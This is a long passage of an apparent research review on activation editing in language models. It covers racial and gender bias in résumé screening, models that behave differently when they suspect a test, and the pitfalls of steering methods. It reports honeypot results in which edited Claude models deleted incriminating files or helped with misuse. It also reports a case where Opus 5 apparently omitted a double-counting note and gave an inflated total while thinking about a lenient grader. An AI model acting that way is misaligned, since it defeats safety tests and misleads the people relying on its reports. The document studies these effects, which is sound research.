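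### Four instructions against bias

Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
- a longer warning, taken from the creators of DiscrimEval, that demographics must not influence the decision, either for or against historically disadvantaged groups
- an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, such as a job requirement that might needlessly exclude protected groups
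- a long statement on fair hiring, which warned that favouring candidates by race in either direction replaces one bias with another

The instruction about hidden assumptions doesn't quite tell the model to ignore race and gender, and it could lead the model to judge some groups more leniently.

In the simple setting, the prompt gave no details about the employer. In the realistic settings, the prompt named a company such as Meta or General Motors and quoted a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also said that only the top 10% of applicants should get an interview. The researchers tested four openly available models and closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

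The table shows the racial gap in interview rates, in percentage points, for the open models, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates. The last column shows the gap after the activation edit.

| Model | Simple setting | With Meta's description | Same, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
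| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

In the simple setting, the instructions seemed to work, as they had in earlier studies. Adding Meta's description produced a gap of almost 12 points in Mistral and 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average the models favoured Black candidates and women, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The closed models' gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

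The gap depended on prompt details that seem unrelated to race. GPT-4o's gap was 1.3 points with the legal reminder and 9.6 with the instruction about hidden assumptions. Gemini's average gap fell from 8.4 points to almost zero when it had to write a short explanation before answering, then rose to 7.4 when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%.

All the published results come from prompts that included one of the four instructions, so the results show that the instructions failed to remove the bias, but not whether they reduced it or caused some of it.

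A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no sign of the bias in the closed models' explanations either, as none mentioned race or gender as a reason. The researchers also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning at length, made a different decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her 20 years of experience and transferable skills. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and one reason it gave was that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

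### Neutralising race and gender

For the activation edit, the researchers estimated one direction for race and one for gender from DiscrimEval's scenarios, not from the résumés. They then neutralised both at every token and layer with the affine edit described earlier. They kept the anti-bias instructions, so the experiment compares instructions alone with instructions plus an edit. They couldn't test the edit on the closed models because those models' activations weren't available.

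After the edit, average gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. With General Motors' description and the demand for the top 10%, the racial gaps were 2.5 to 5.7 points before the edit and at most 0.6 points in either direction after it.

Averaging over four instructions can hide gaps in opposite directions. With Meta's description, the edited Gemma 3 12B favoured white candidates by 2.7 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 points under another. Under one instruction, it still favoured women by 5.4 points. Some of the remaining gaps were probably due to chance, since each figure comes from 222 pairs of résumés and a single changed decision moves it by almost half a point.

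The edit also had unwanted side effects. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Mistral's score fell by 0.10 percentage points, Gemma 2 27B's by 0.48, Gemma 3 27B's by 1.11 and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.71. In the simple setting, no model's overall interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points, but in the realistic setting with Meta's description, Gemma 3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points and Mistral's fell by 6.8.

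Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias. The rates for each group support this for Mistral but not for Gemma 3 12B:

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |

After the edit, Mistral treated white candidates almost as before and stopped favouring Black ones. Gemma 3 12B became more lenient towards everyone, which removing a racial preference can't explain, so the edit must have changed something else too, perhaps how strict the model was. But this leniency doesn't account for the smaller gap between Black and white candidates. If race had kept the same effect in log-odds, the higher interview rate would have reduced the gap only from 10.3 points to about 9.

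The Mistral result is the best evidence that a model used race in these decisions, because a gap of nearly 12 points disappeared after the edit, while the résumés and instructions stayed the same and general ability hardly changed. The published results include no control edit along random directions and no blinded baseline. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether Mistral would have interviewed about 33% of these candidates if it had never known their race.

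### A college instead of a name

The researchers also tested whether models would infer race without a name. They anonymised the résumés and added one line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta, so the two groups were matched by region.

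With Meta's description, all four open models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse:

| Model | Gap before the edit | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 | −1.0 |

The paper's abstract says that biases from college affiliations also remain invisible in the models' reasoning. But the explanations that the paper reports checking came from closed models evaluating candidates whose names signalled race, not from these runs.

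The researchers acknowledge that a college affiliation can signal prestige, region or academic focus as well as race, and they chose colleges of broadly similar standing to limit this. Prestige could explain the original gaps only if the models rated Howard and Morehouse as more prestigious than Georgetown and Emory. Morehouse is a men's college, so naming it could also reveal the candidate's gender, but these models tended to favour women, which would have narrowed the gap.

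The researchers consider the edit their strongest evidence that race was responsible for the gap. They had estimated the race direction from a separate dataset in which names signalled race, so there was no obvious reason for it to contain information about particular colleges. Yet the edit removed most of the gap or reversed it.

The edit could still have reduced an effect of prestige if the model represented prestige and race along overlapping directions. Suppose a later component reads prestige along a direction whose cosine similarity with the race direction is 0.6. Holding the projection onto the race direction constant leaves 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of the difference in prestige that reaches this component, so the effect would fall by only about a third. The two directions would have to be almost the same for the edit to remove nearly all of it. Real models are less simple, and this edit also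 neutralised gender, but a modest overlap does not convincingly explain why the gaps vanished.

A property that correlates with race in both datasets is harder to rule out. For example, distinctively Black names and historically Black colleges may both suggest that a candidate has overcome disadvantage, and a model might reward that. The race direction would then also include disadvantage, and the edit would remove both. The researchers who repaired DiscrimEval found that its published versions differ in more than race and gender, which adds to the uncertainty.

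Comparing two majority-white colleges of different standing would help test whether prestige explains the result. If the model preferred one of them and the race edit did not change that preference, prestige would be a much less likely explanation. Comparing candidates who differed in family income but not in race would provide a similar check for disadvantage. So far, the college experiment shows that the models relied on something that names and colleges both convey, and race is the simplest explanation.

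### An earlier edit that generalised poorly

The race direction was not certain to work on new material. A few months earlier, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) had reported a similar comparison on two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided on university admissions and job applications from a name and a few qualifications. Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants, while Llama favoured Asian and Latino ones in hiring.

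Instructions worked badly here too. The researchers scored bias from 0 to 50, based on how much decisions varied by race among applicants with the same qualifications. Telling Gemma not to discriminate in hiring raised its score from 8.55 to 20.34. Four of the six instructions lowered the score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant.

For the edit, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search. They trained a subspace so that swapping its contents between two applicants would produce the same decision as swapping their names. Replacing each applicant's values in this subspace with an average across races reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. The subspace for admissions also helped reduce bias in hiring, but the edit could fail when the researchers changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race outright. The edits to Llama generalised even less well.

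One possible reason is that the training targeted decisions, so the subspace could include any information in a name that affected them, including implied gender or class. The subspace took up 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Karvonen and Marks used a single direction for race and estimated it without using any hiring decisions, so its success on real résumés is better evidence that it captures race. But they also used larger models and edited every layer, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered.

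### Does the bias always run the same way?

Later audits found smaller gaps in simple prompts. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.12 points. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest OpenAI model they tested, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

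These prompts had no anti-bias instruction, which suggests that such instructions aren't the only reason models favour Black candidates. But the prompts also left out the description of the company's culture and the demand for the top 10%, which had revealed larger gaps in 2025. Without those additions, GPT-4o had also looked nearly unbiased by race.

The wording of a job advert can also reverse the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the adverts given to six models. Adverts that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered female candidates' scores, and adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered non-white candidates' scores. The direction may also depend on what the model is asked to judge. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more qualified and more hirable than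 men but recommended lower pay for them. Neither of the two anti-bias prompts tested in that paper was effective.

Setting a concept to a neutral value doesn't require knowing which group the model will favour, which helps when the bias can change direction. None of these later audits tried such an edit, so we don't know whether the 2025 edit would remove a bias against women as effectively as it removed one in their favour.

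### Perceived competence

If a model uses race or gender, it might do so by judging some candidates to be more competent. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such a judgement in three small models. They estimated a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences written by apparent beginners. Then they steered along it while the models assessed the same 111 résumés. The table gives the share of candidates that each model would hire:

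| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering along this direction clearly changed the decisions, but that doesn't show that the direction explained why real candidates got different decisions. Without steering, the candidates Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

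In a separate test, users asked questions about their work and added a detail such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The researchers compared the model's internal score for the user's expertise with the reading level of its answer. They report that the internal score varied with race, gender and income, while the reading level varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender. They argue that a model's internal representation of a user can therefore be biased in ways its behaviour doesn't reveal. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the caption of the figure that plots both measures reports no significant differences by race or gender.

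The results in the paper's appendix don't support its extension of the argument to hiring. Neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly between groups. For Gemma 2 2B, the four groups' average expertise scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07.

So the study shows one way race could affect a hiring decision, but doesn't show that it did. Its hiring prompts had no company description, and Karvonen and Marks had found almost no bias without one. The researchers could test this more closely by adding a description, neutralising race and checking whether the expertise scores of Black and white candidates moved closer together. If they did, the researchers could hold expertise fixed and see how much of the racial gap in hiring decisions remained.

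### What alignment training changes

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examines where the preference comes from. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then to follow instructions and behave as people want, which is called alignment training. The researchers had each of 29 models make 70,800 choices between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. Each résumé explicitly stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The researchers estimated how much each attribute and qualification changed the log-odds of being chosen.

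Models with alignment training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of models, each with one model that had this training and one that didn't, the training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%.

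But alignment training also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The models without it barely responded to anything in the résumés. We can take this into account by expressing each attribute as an equivalent amount of work experience. For women before alignment training, the calculation is:

0.0255 (effect of being a woman) ÷ 0.0938 (effect of one more year's experience) ≈ 0.27 years, or 3.3 months

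The same calculation with the study's other estimates gives:

| Attribute | Before alignment training | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

By this measure, gender and race gained only a little influence relative to experience, and disability lost some. The effects grew mostly because the models became more responsive to the whole résumé. A larger effect still matters to the candidates, but it doesn't mean that alignment training taught the models to respond to race in particular.

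The study supports the 2025 interpretation in two ways. First, the models favoured Black candidates when the résumé stated race directly, so the preference doesn't depend on what else a name or a college implies. Second, the models penalised disabled candidates, which makes a general preference for disadvantaged people a less likely explanation of the college results, although the models might treat disability differently from poverty.

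Wang and colleagues provide more limited evidence about the models' internals. They changed one label in the text, such as the candidate's race, and measured how far the activations at the last token moved towards choosing that candidate. In the final layer of Olmo 3 32B, alignment training raised this measure by 0.440 for race and 0.267 for gender, and lowered it by 0.083 for disability. The measure follows the decision itself, so it confirms that the label affected the decision, which the model's choices had already shown, but it doesn't identify which representation carried the effect. Neutralising the representation of race in the same model before and after alignment training would show whether the training made the model's decisions depend more on it.

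## Do models act on the belief that they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. The model usually infers this from the whole scenario rather than from any one passage. Evaluation awareness matters because developers rely on safety tests when deciding whether to release a model, and the results mean little if the model behaves differently outside tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

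A model that believes it is being tested might refuse a harmful request because it expects someone to grade the answer, or comply because it expects no real consequences.

### Telling a model that a scenario is real

The simplest way to check this with prompts would be to add "This is not a test" and see whether the model behaves differently. But people rarely say this about real work, so the sentence may make the model suspect a test. If its behavior doesn't change, the model may not have believed the sentence. Adding "This is a test" would show only how the model behaves when told it is being tested.

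Researchers can instead change the clues. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests. The realistic version might ask for a forged transcript from Stanford University, and the hypothetical version for one from "Test University". The reasoning model QwQ-32B carried out 36.2% of the realistic requests and 69.7% of the hypothetical ones. But a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist harms nobody, so a model could treat the two versions differently without considering whether it was being tested.

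Asking a model whether it is being tested introduces the idea, so the answer doesn't reveal what the model had recognised earlier. Relying on its spontaneous remarks avoids this problem but misses many cases of recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, but raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time. The figures for the older Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%.

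### Inhibiting the representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic edited the activations instead, and published the results in 2025 in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document that describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model can delete incriminating files during a maintenance window, when the system won't log the deletion.

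The researchers used some vectors that were sparse autoencoder features, including one for "fake or suspicious content", and others that came from pairs of sentences. The "Testing vs. Conversation" vector, for example, was the difference between the activations for a sentence about an assistant "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and those for a sentence about one having a conversation. They inhibited each vector by subtracting a multiple of it while the model ran, which could push the activations past the value that an ordinary conversation would produce.

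In over 80% of the honeypots, the unedited Sonnet 4.5 said that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved in any of them. Inhibiting any of the vectors made such remarks less common. Inhibiting some of them also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, but for most vectors the rate was 1–5% or zero. As a control, the researchers perturbed the model along ten random autoencoder features, which reduced the remarks less and never caused misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4, also unedited, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots.

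The control is a better match for the features than for the sentence-pair vectors. The random features had the same length as the other features, but the sentence-pair vectors varied in length. The researchers had also tuned the strength of the edits to get large effects without garbled output.

The effect depended on the scenario:

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no edit | Misbehaved, no edit | Misbehaved, with inhibition |
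|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The unedited model refused to delete the incriminating files and said nothing about a test. With "Testing vs. Conversation" inhibited, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unedited model may therefore have recognised the test without mentioning it. Anthropic also considers that the edit may have made the model take every available action without weighing the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning.

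To check whether the features mattered in unedited runs, the researchers collected 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the features affect ordinary behaviour, though they explain little of it.

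Anthropic points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, so the effect does not require the model to be scheming to pass.

### A narrower effect in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the experiment with four vectors built from contrasting prompts. Two used a varied set of prompts about evaluation and deployment, the third contrasted testing with conversation, and the fourth contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. This time the controls also came from pairs of sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The researchers scaled each vector to a tenth of the typical activation length before subtracting it, which was about the largest size that didn't cause odd output.

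They ran the edited model through automated audits, in which one AI model sets up scenarios for it and another scores its behaviour. Inhibiting "Testing vs. Conversation" reduced the model's remarks about tests and moderately increased its misbehaviour. It misbehaved more than the unedited Opus 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5. The increase was mainly in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model and with harmful instructions from the operator. Power-seeking and unprompted deception rose less. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects on remarks about tests and on misbehaviour.

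In other tests, inhibition made almost no difference. Opus 4.6 still almost never blackmailed anyone, framed someone for a crime or sabotaged research. It still resisted instructions to deceive users, and its scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly. If it had been hiding what it knew because it suspected a test, inhibition might have raised those scores.

However, the edit may not have removed the belief. The researchers examined the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Inhibition almost eliminated Opus 4.6's remarks about being tested, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of test awareness in a fairly high share of the transcripts. The blackmail result is therefore weak evidence about what Opus 4.6 would do if it didn't suspect a test at all.

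The oracle may also have overestimated how much awareness remained. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the oracle mentioned an evaluation at any of them. If the oracle did so by mistake at 2% of tokens, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% of transcripts from a model that was unaware of being tested.

### Two readings of the audits

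Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in misuse. One is that Opus 4.6 behaves better when it suspects a test, so tests understate how often it would help with misuse in deployment. The other is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. A real harmful request might raise the same suspicion, and the model would then refuse it too.

Suppose the model complies with 2% of harmful requests in a test, and with 6% when researchers inhibit the representation. Real users who sent similar requests would succeed about 6% of the time on the first reading, but only about 2% on the second, because the representation would be active for them as well.

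To find out which reading is right, a developer could match real harmful requests from users with test requests of the same kind and severity. It could compare how active the representation is in each set and how often the unedited model complies. Replaying a user's exact words adds no clue that the request is a test. If inhibiting the representation also made the model comply with more of the real requests, the model would be using the representation to refuse real misuse, as the second reading predicts. This method suits single requests better than long tasks, where someone has to simulate the responses to the model's actions.

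Both readings depend on the vector representing only testing, but it may represent more. Subtracting "Testing vs. Conversation" pushes the model towards an ordinary conversation with a user, which might simply make it more willing to do what the user asks. That would fit the audits, where cooperation rose most. In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, too, the increase came from the model passively complying with harmful directions rather than pursuing its own goals.

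Anthropic considered a related problem, that the Sonnet 4.5 vectors might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. It thought this was less likely because the contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad conduct. But if the model has learned to be careful in tests, a sentence about testing could activate caution without mentioning it.

The sentences about trains can't rule this out, because they have nothing to do with how to treat a user. A better control would contrast a user the assistant trusts with one it doesn't, without mentioning testing. If steering towards trust increased misuse just as much, the original result would be poor evidence about evaluation awareness in particular.

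### Reading Opus 5 without editing it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a natural language autoencoder in its section on the model's internals. This tool translates the activations at each token into a short description. The researchers applied it to transcripts that their monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. They often found that the model represented its task as having a grader or a hidden test to satisfy.

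In one transcript, the model had to audit expenses, and nothing in the prompt mentioned grading. It noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. The descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report gave the inflated total without the note.

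If the description is accurate, the model worked carelessly here while thinking about a grader, whereas in the honeypots, awareness of being evaluated seemed to encourage good behaviour. But the researchers didn't edit this representation, so the model might have left out the note even without it. Since they chose transcripts that already looked concerning, the finding doesn't show how common such thoughts are.

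Opus 5 also mentioned evaluation less often in its audits than the models Anthropic compared it with, and Anthropic couldn't identify why. The model is good at recognising tests when asked. When the UK AI Security Institute showed it real deployment data alongside synthetic reproductions, it told them apart 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. In the institute's own tests, Opus 5 actively continued an attempt to compromise safety research in only 2 of 1,482 samples, but the institute cautions that the model might have recognised the tests without mentioning it.

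### Opposite effects in other models

Abdelnabi and Salem edited three open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They trained a probe to distinguish passages of reasoning that mentioned a test from passages that didn't. They then found the 800 rows of the model's weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction, and added the direction to those rows or subtracted it. This changes the model's parameters rather than its activations, but the aim is the same. The table shows how often each model carried out the realistic versions of the harmful requests:

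| Model | No edit | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Reducing test awareness doubled Qwen3's compliance with harmful requests, which resembles the Claude results. But reducing it in QwQ made the model more cautious, and increasing it made QwQ much more likely to comply. So greater test awareness does not always make models behave better.

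The edit also changed more than one belief. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, increasing awareness raised the share of QwQ's responses that recognised an evaluation from 22.9% to 54.7%, and the share that treated the scenario as hypothetical from 28.1% to 58.9%. The second belief could explain the extra compliance, because a forged transcript seems harmless if the university and the user are both fictional.

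The main comparison doesn't include edits along random directions. This matters most for Qwen3, because its compliance rose with both edits. Abdelnabi and Salem counted a request as carried out whenever the model filled in the tool call, whatever it wrote there. When a judge assessed the models' longer written answers to other harmful requests, the edits had no significant effect on compliance.

### A model trained to mark tests

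This would be easier to study if researchers knew when a model had recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to train Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it had. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that print the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to print the symbol without discussing evaluation in its reasoning.

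They then tried to change how often the symbol appeared. Some prompts added a statement about the situation. In other runs, the researchers steered the activations with a vector built from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The table shows how often the model printed the symbol for exam questions (MMLU), harmful requests (HarmBench) and messages from real users (WildChat):

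| Condition | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement or steering | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Prompt: an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Steering towards evaluation | 99.9% | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| Prompt: not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Prompt: deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Steering towards deployment | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Telling the model that it was in an evaluation usually had a larger effect than steering, as expected from earlier comparisons of the two methods. The effect of telling it the opposite depended on the wording. Telling it that this was "not an evaluation" almost eliminated the symbol, but telling it that this was "deployment" reduced the symbol less than steering did on every dataset. The researchers suggest that the model can believe, without contradiction, both that it is deployed and that someone is evaluating it.

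The prompts' large effect doesn't show that they changed what the model believed. An MMLU question still looks like an exam question even if the prompt says it isn't one. The model had learned a rule that connects the symbol with evaluation, so it could apply that rule to the prompt's statement without believing it.

The symbol may also track the wrong kind of awareness for safety research. It appeared more often on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that it was answering a test question, but slightly less often where that model had suspected that the user was testing its behaviour, which is what matters in a honeypot.

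### Vectors that steer but do not detect

A vector that changes a model's behaviour may be a poor measure of what the model had recognised before the edit. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models using vectors built from the same 16 pairs of prompts. In every model, the vector from the best layer distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages fairly well. But a prompt's score on that vector barely predicted whether the model would mention an evaluation in its answer. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in most of the models it was no stronger than the correlation for random directions.

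Part of the reason is that the models hardly ever mentioned evaluation, with no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. If 6% of answers mention it and the rest are tied at zero, even a perfect predictor has a rank correlation of only about 0.41.

Steering towards evaluation made the models mention it more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by up to 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some edits made it return nothing. The experiment measured only what the models said about evaluation, not whether they behaved more safely.

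The model that prints § shows the same gap. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether different methods could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random run with the symbol above a random run without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Just before the model began to reason, the best of 22 readings from the Jacobian lens had a median score of 0.717 across four datasets. The best probe scored 0.661, the best activation oracle reading scored 0.632, and the vector that had worked best for steering scored 0.485.

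The researchers built all these methods on the original Qwen model, and the later training may have changed how it represents evaluation. But the vector still controlled the symbol in the trained model, so it must still have been relevant. Similarly, inhibiting the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector in Claude Opus 4.6 made the model more willing to help with misuse, but its unedited position along that vector may not be what normally makes it refuse.

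## When does an activation edit mislead, and which controls catch it?

An activation edit can change an answer that didn't depend on the concept, or fail to change one that did. In the Claude audits, for example, subtracting "Testing vs. Conversation" may have changed how the model treated its user as well as whether it represented the situation as a test. Both errors have several causes, and no single control catches them all.

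### Directions that carry more than their label

If the women in the firm's sample have less experience than the men, the gender direction will also include experience, so setting Margaret's projection to the men's average may make her seem more experienced.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues found signs of such overlap in real models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026). They built SteerScope, a set of tests for what steering changes besides its target, and used it to test 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on two Gemma 2 models. Weak steering towards some concepts raised the smaller model's score on exam questions. When they reversed the direction, the gain disappeared or became a loss. A general disturbance should affect the score about equally in either direction, so the concepts probably overlapped with something the exam required.

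The firm can remove a suspected overlap before it edits. It estimates a direction e for experience and subtracts that part from the gender direction u:

u′ = u − (u·e)e

If u = (0.6, 0.8) and e = (0, 1), removing u's component along e leaves (0.6, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length one. An edit along (1, 0) doesn't change the projection onto e. But the firm has to suspect that u and e overlap before it can remove the overlap.

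Features found without labels can get the wrong name. Researchers usually name a feature or neuron after the texts that activate it most. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the top examples for one neuron can suggest different meanings in different datasets. A feature that seems to mean "woman" in a set of résumés might respond to nursing elsewhere. Researchers should name the feature using one dataset, then test the name by predicting which texts in another dataset will activate the feature and what editing it will do.

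### Activations the model never produces

An edit can also push activations outside the range any text produces. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such edits can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. The model's answer then shows what it can do in an unnatural state.

Strong edits also do general damage. SteerScope graded how clearly each reply expressed the target concept, from 0 to 2, and measured eleven possible side effects, covering fluency, relevance, ability, bias and safety. On the smaller model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which varies the steering strength by token, raised the concept grade by 1.20 points and worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 11% of their ranges. On the larger model, the figures were 1.30 points and 12%.

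For methods with adjustable strength, stronger effects generally came with more damage. Any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt also did more damage than the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues had weighted the eleven measures equally, so they tested whether this second result held under other weights. It held in more than 99.8% of draws when the weights were drawn uniformly at random. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, it held in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

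A test of reliance should do less damage, because swapping one ordinary value for another usually takes a weaker edit, but the firm has to check. It can move Margaret's projection in steps from 2 to −1, the average for men, and then beyond it. An effect that appears only at −4, a value no real résumé has, is not evidence about real candidates. The effect may not grow gradually, because some representations switch sharply from one value to another.

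An edited activation can be abnormal even when its projection onto the gender direction is normal. For example, Margaret's edited activations might contain both a gender value typical of a man and information about her women's rowing team, which rarely occur together in the model.

### A part with a larger effect than the whole

Some methods train a subspace to change the output, which creates another problem. Makelov and colleagues describe two kinds of direction that such training can combine. A disconnected direction differs between the two texts, but no later component reads it. A dormant direction can affect the output, but has the same value for both texts. Together they form an illusory direction:

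v = (disconnected direction + dormant direction) / √2

Suppose the first number in an activation is the position along the disconnected direction, and the second is the position along the dormant one. Margaret's activation is (3, 0) and Jason's is (−1, 0). Copying Jason's whole activation into Margaret's run leaves the second number at 0, so the verdict stays the same. Copying only his position along v gives a different result:

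v = (1, 1)/√2

h′ = (3, 0) + (−1/√2 − 3/√2)v = (3, 0) − (2, 2) = (1, −2)

The second number is now −2, and the verdict can change because the edit has made the model use a difference that it did not use before.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a task where the model reads a sentence with two names and must predict the right one. They used distributed alignment search on an MLP layer to identify a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote the study as finding that patching the direction moved the output by 46.7% on its measure, while patching the layer's whole activation moved it by −8%, slightly the wrong way.

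They also prove more generally that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, patching along v changes the second number by −2, and patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, changes it by +2, for a total of zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts change the output in the opposite direction.

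Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such parts. In a test on film reviews with six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the last activation before the output. Patching this direction moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they changed the training objective to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

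To check for this error, the firm can patch the whole activation at the same place and compare the results. It can also estimate the direction without training it to change verdicts. In the example, the difference between Jason and Margaret is (−4, 0), which lies entirely along the disconnected direction, so an edit along it correctly has no effect. Karvonen and Marks estimated their race direction from differences in means, so this objection is weaker against their hiring results.

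Researchers disagree about what the illusory direction shows. Tanyel and Ayvaz mention a reply in which Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. Makelov and colleagues give an equivalent description, in which the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out. They find it implausible that the model learned this arrangement, because such a pair probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along. On either view, the layer as a whole passes on almost no effect, so reporting only the trained direction in an audit would exaggerate the layer's role.

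They don't reject subspace patching in general. In the same task, they found a single direction in the residual stream that represented the names' positions, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's components.

### A mapping that can fit any account

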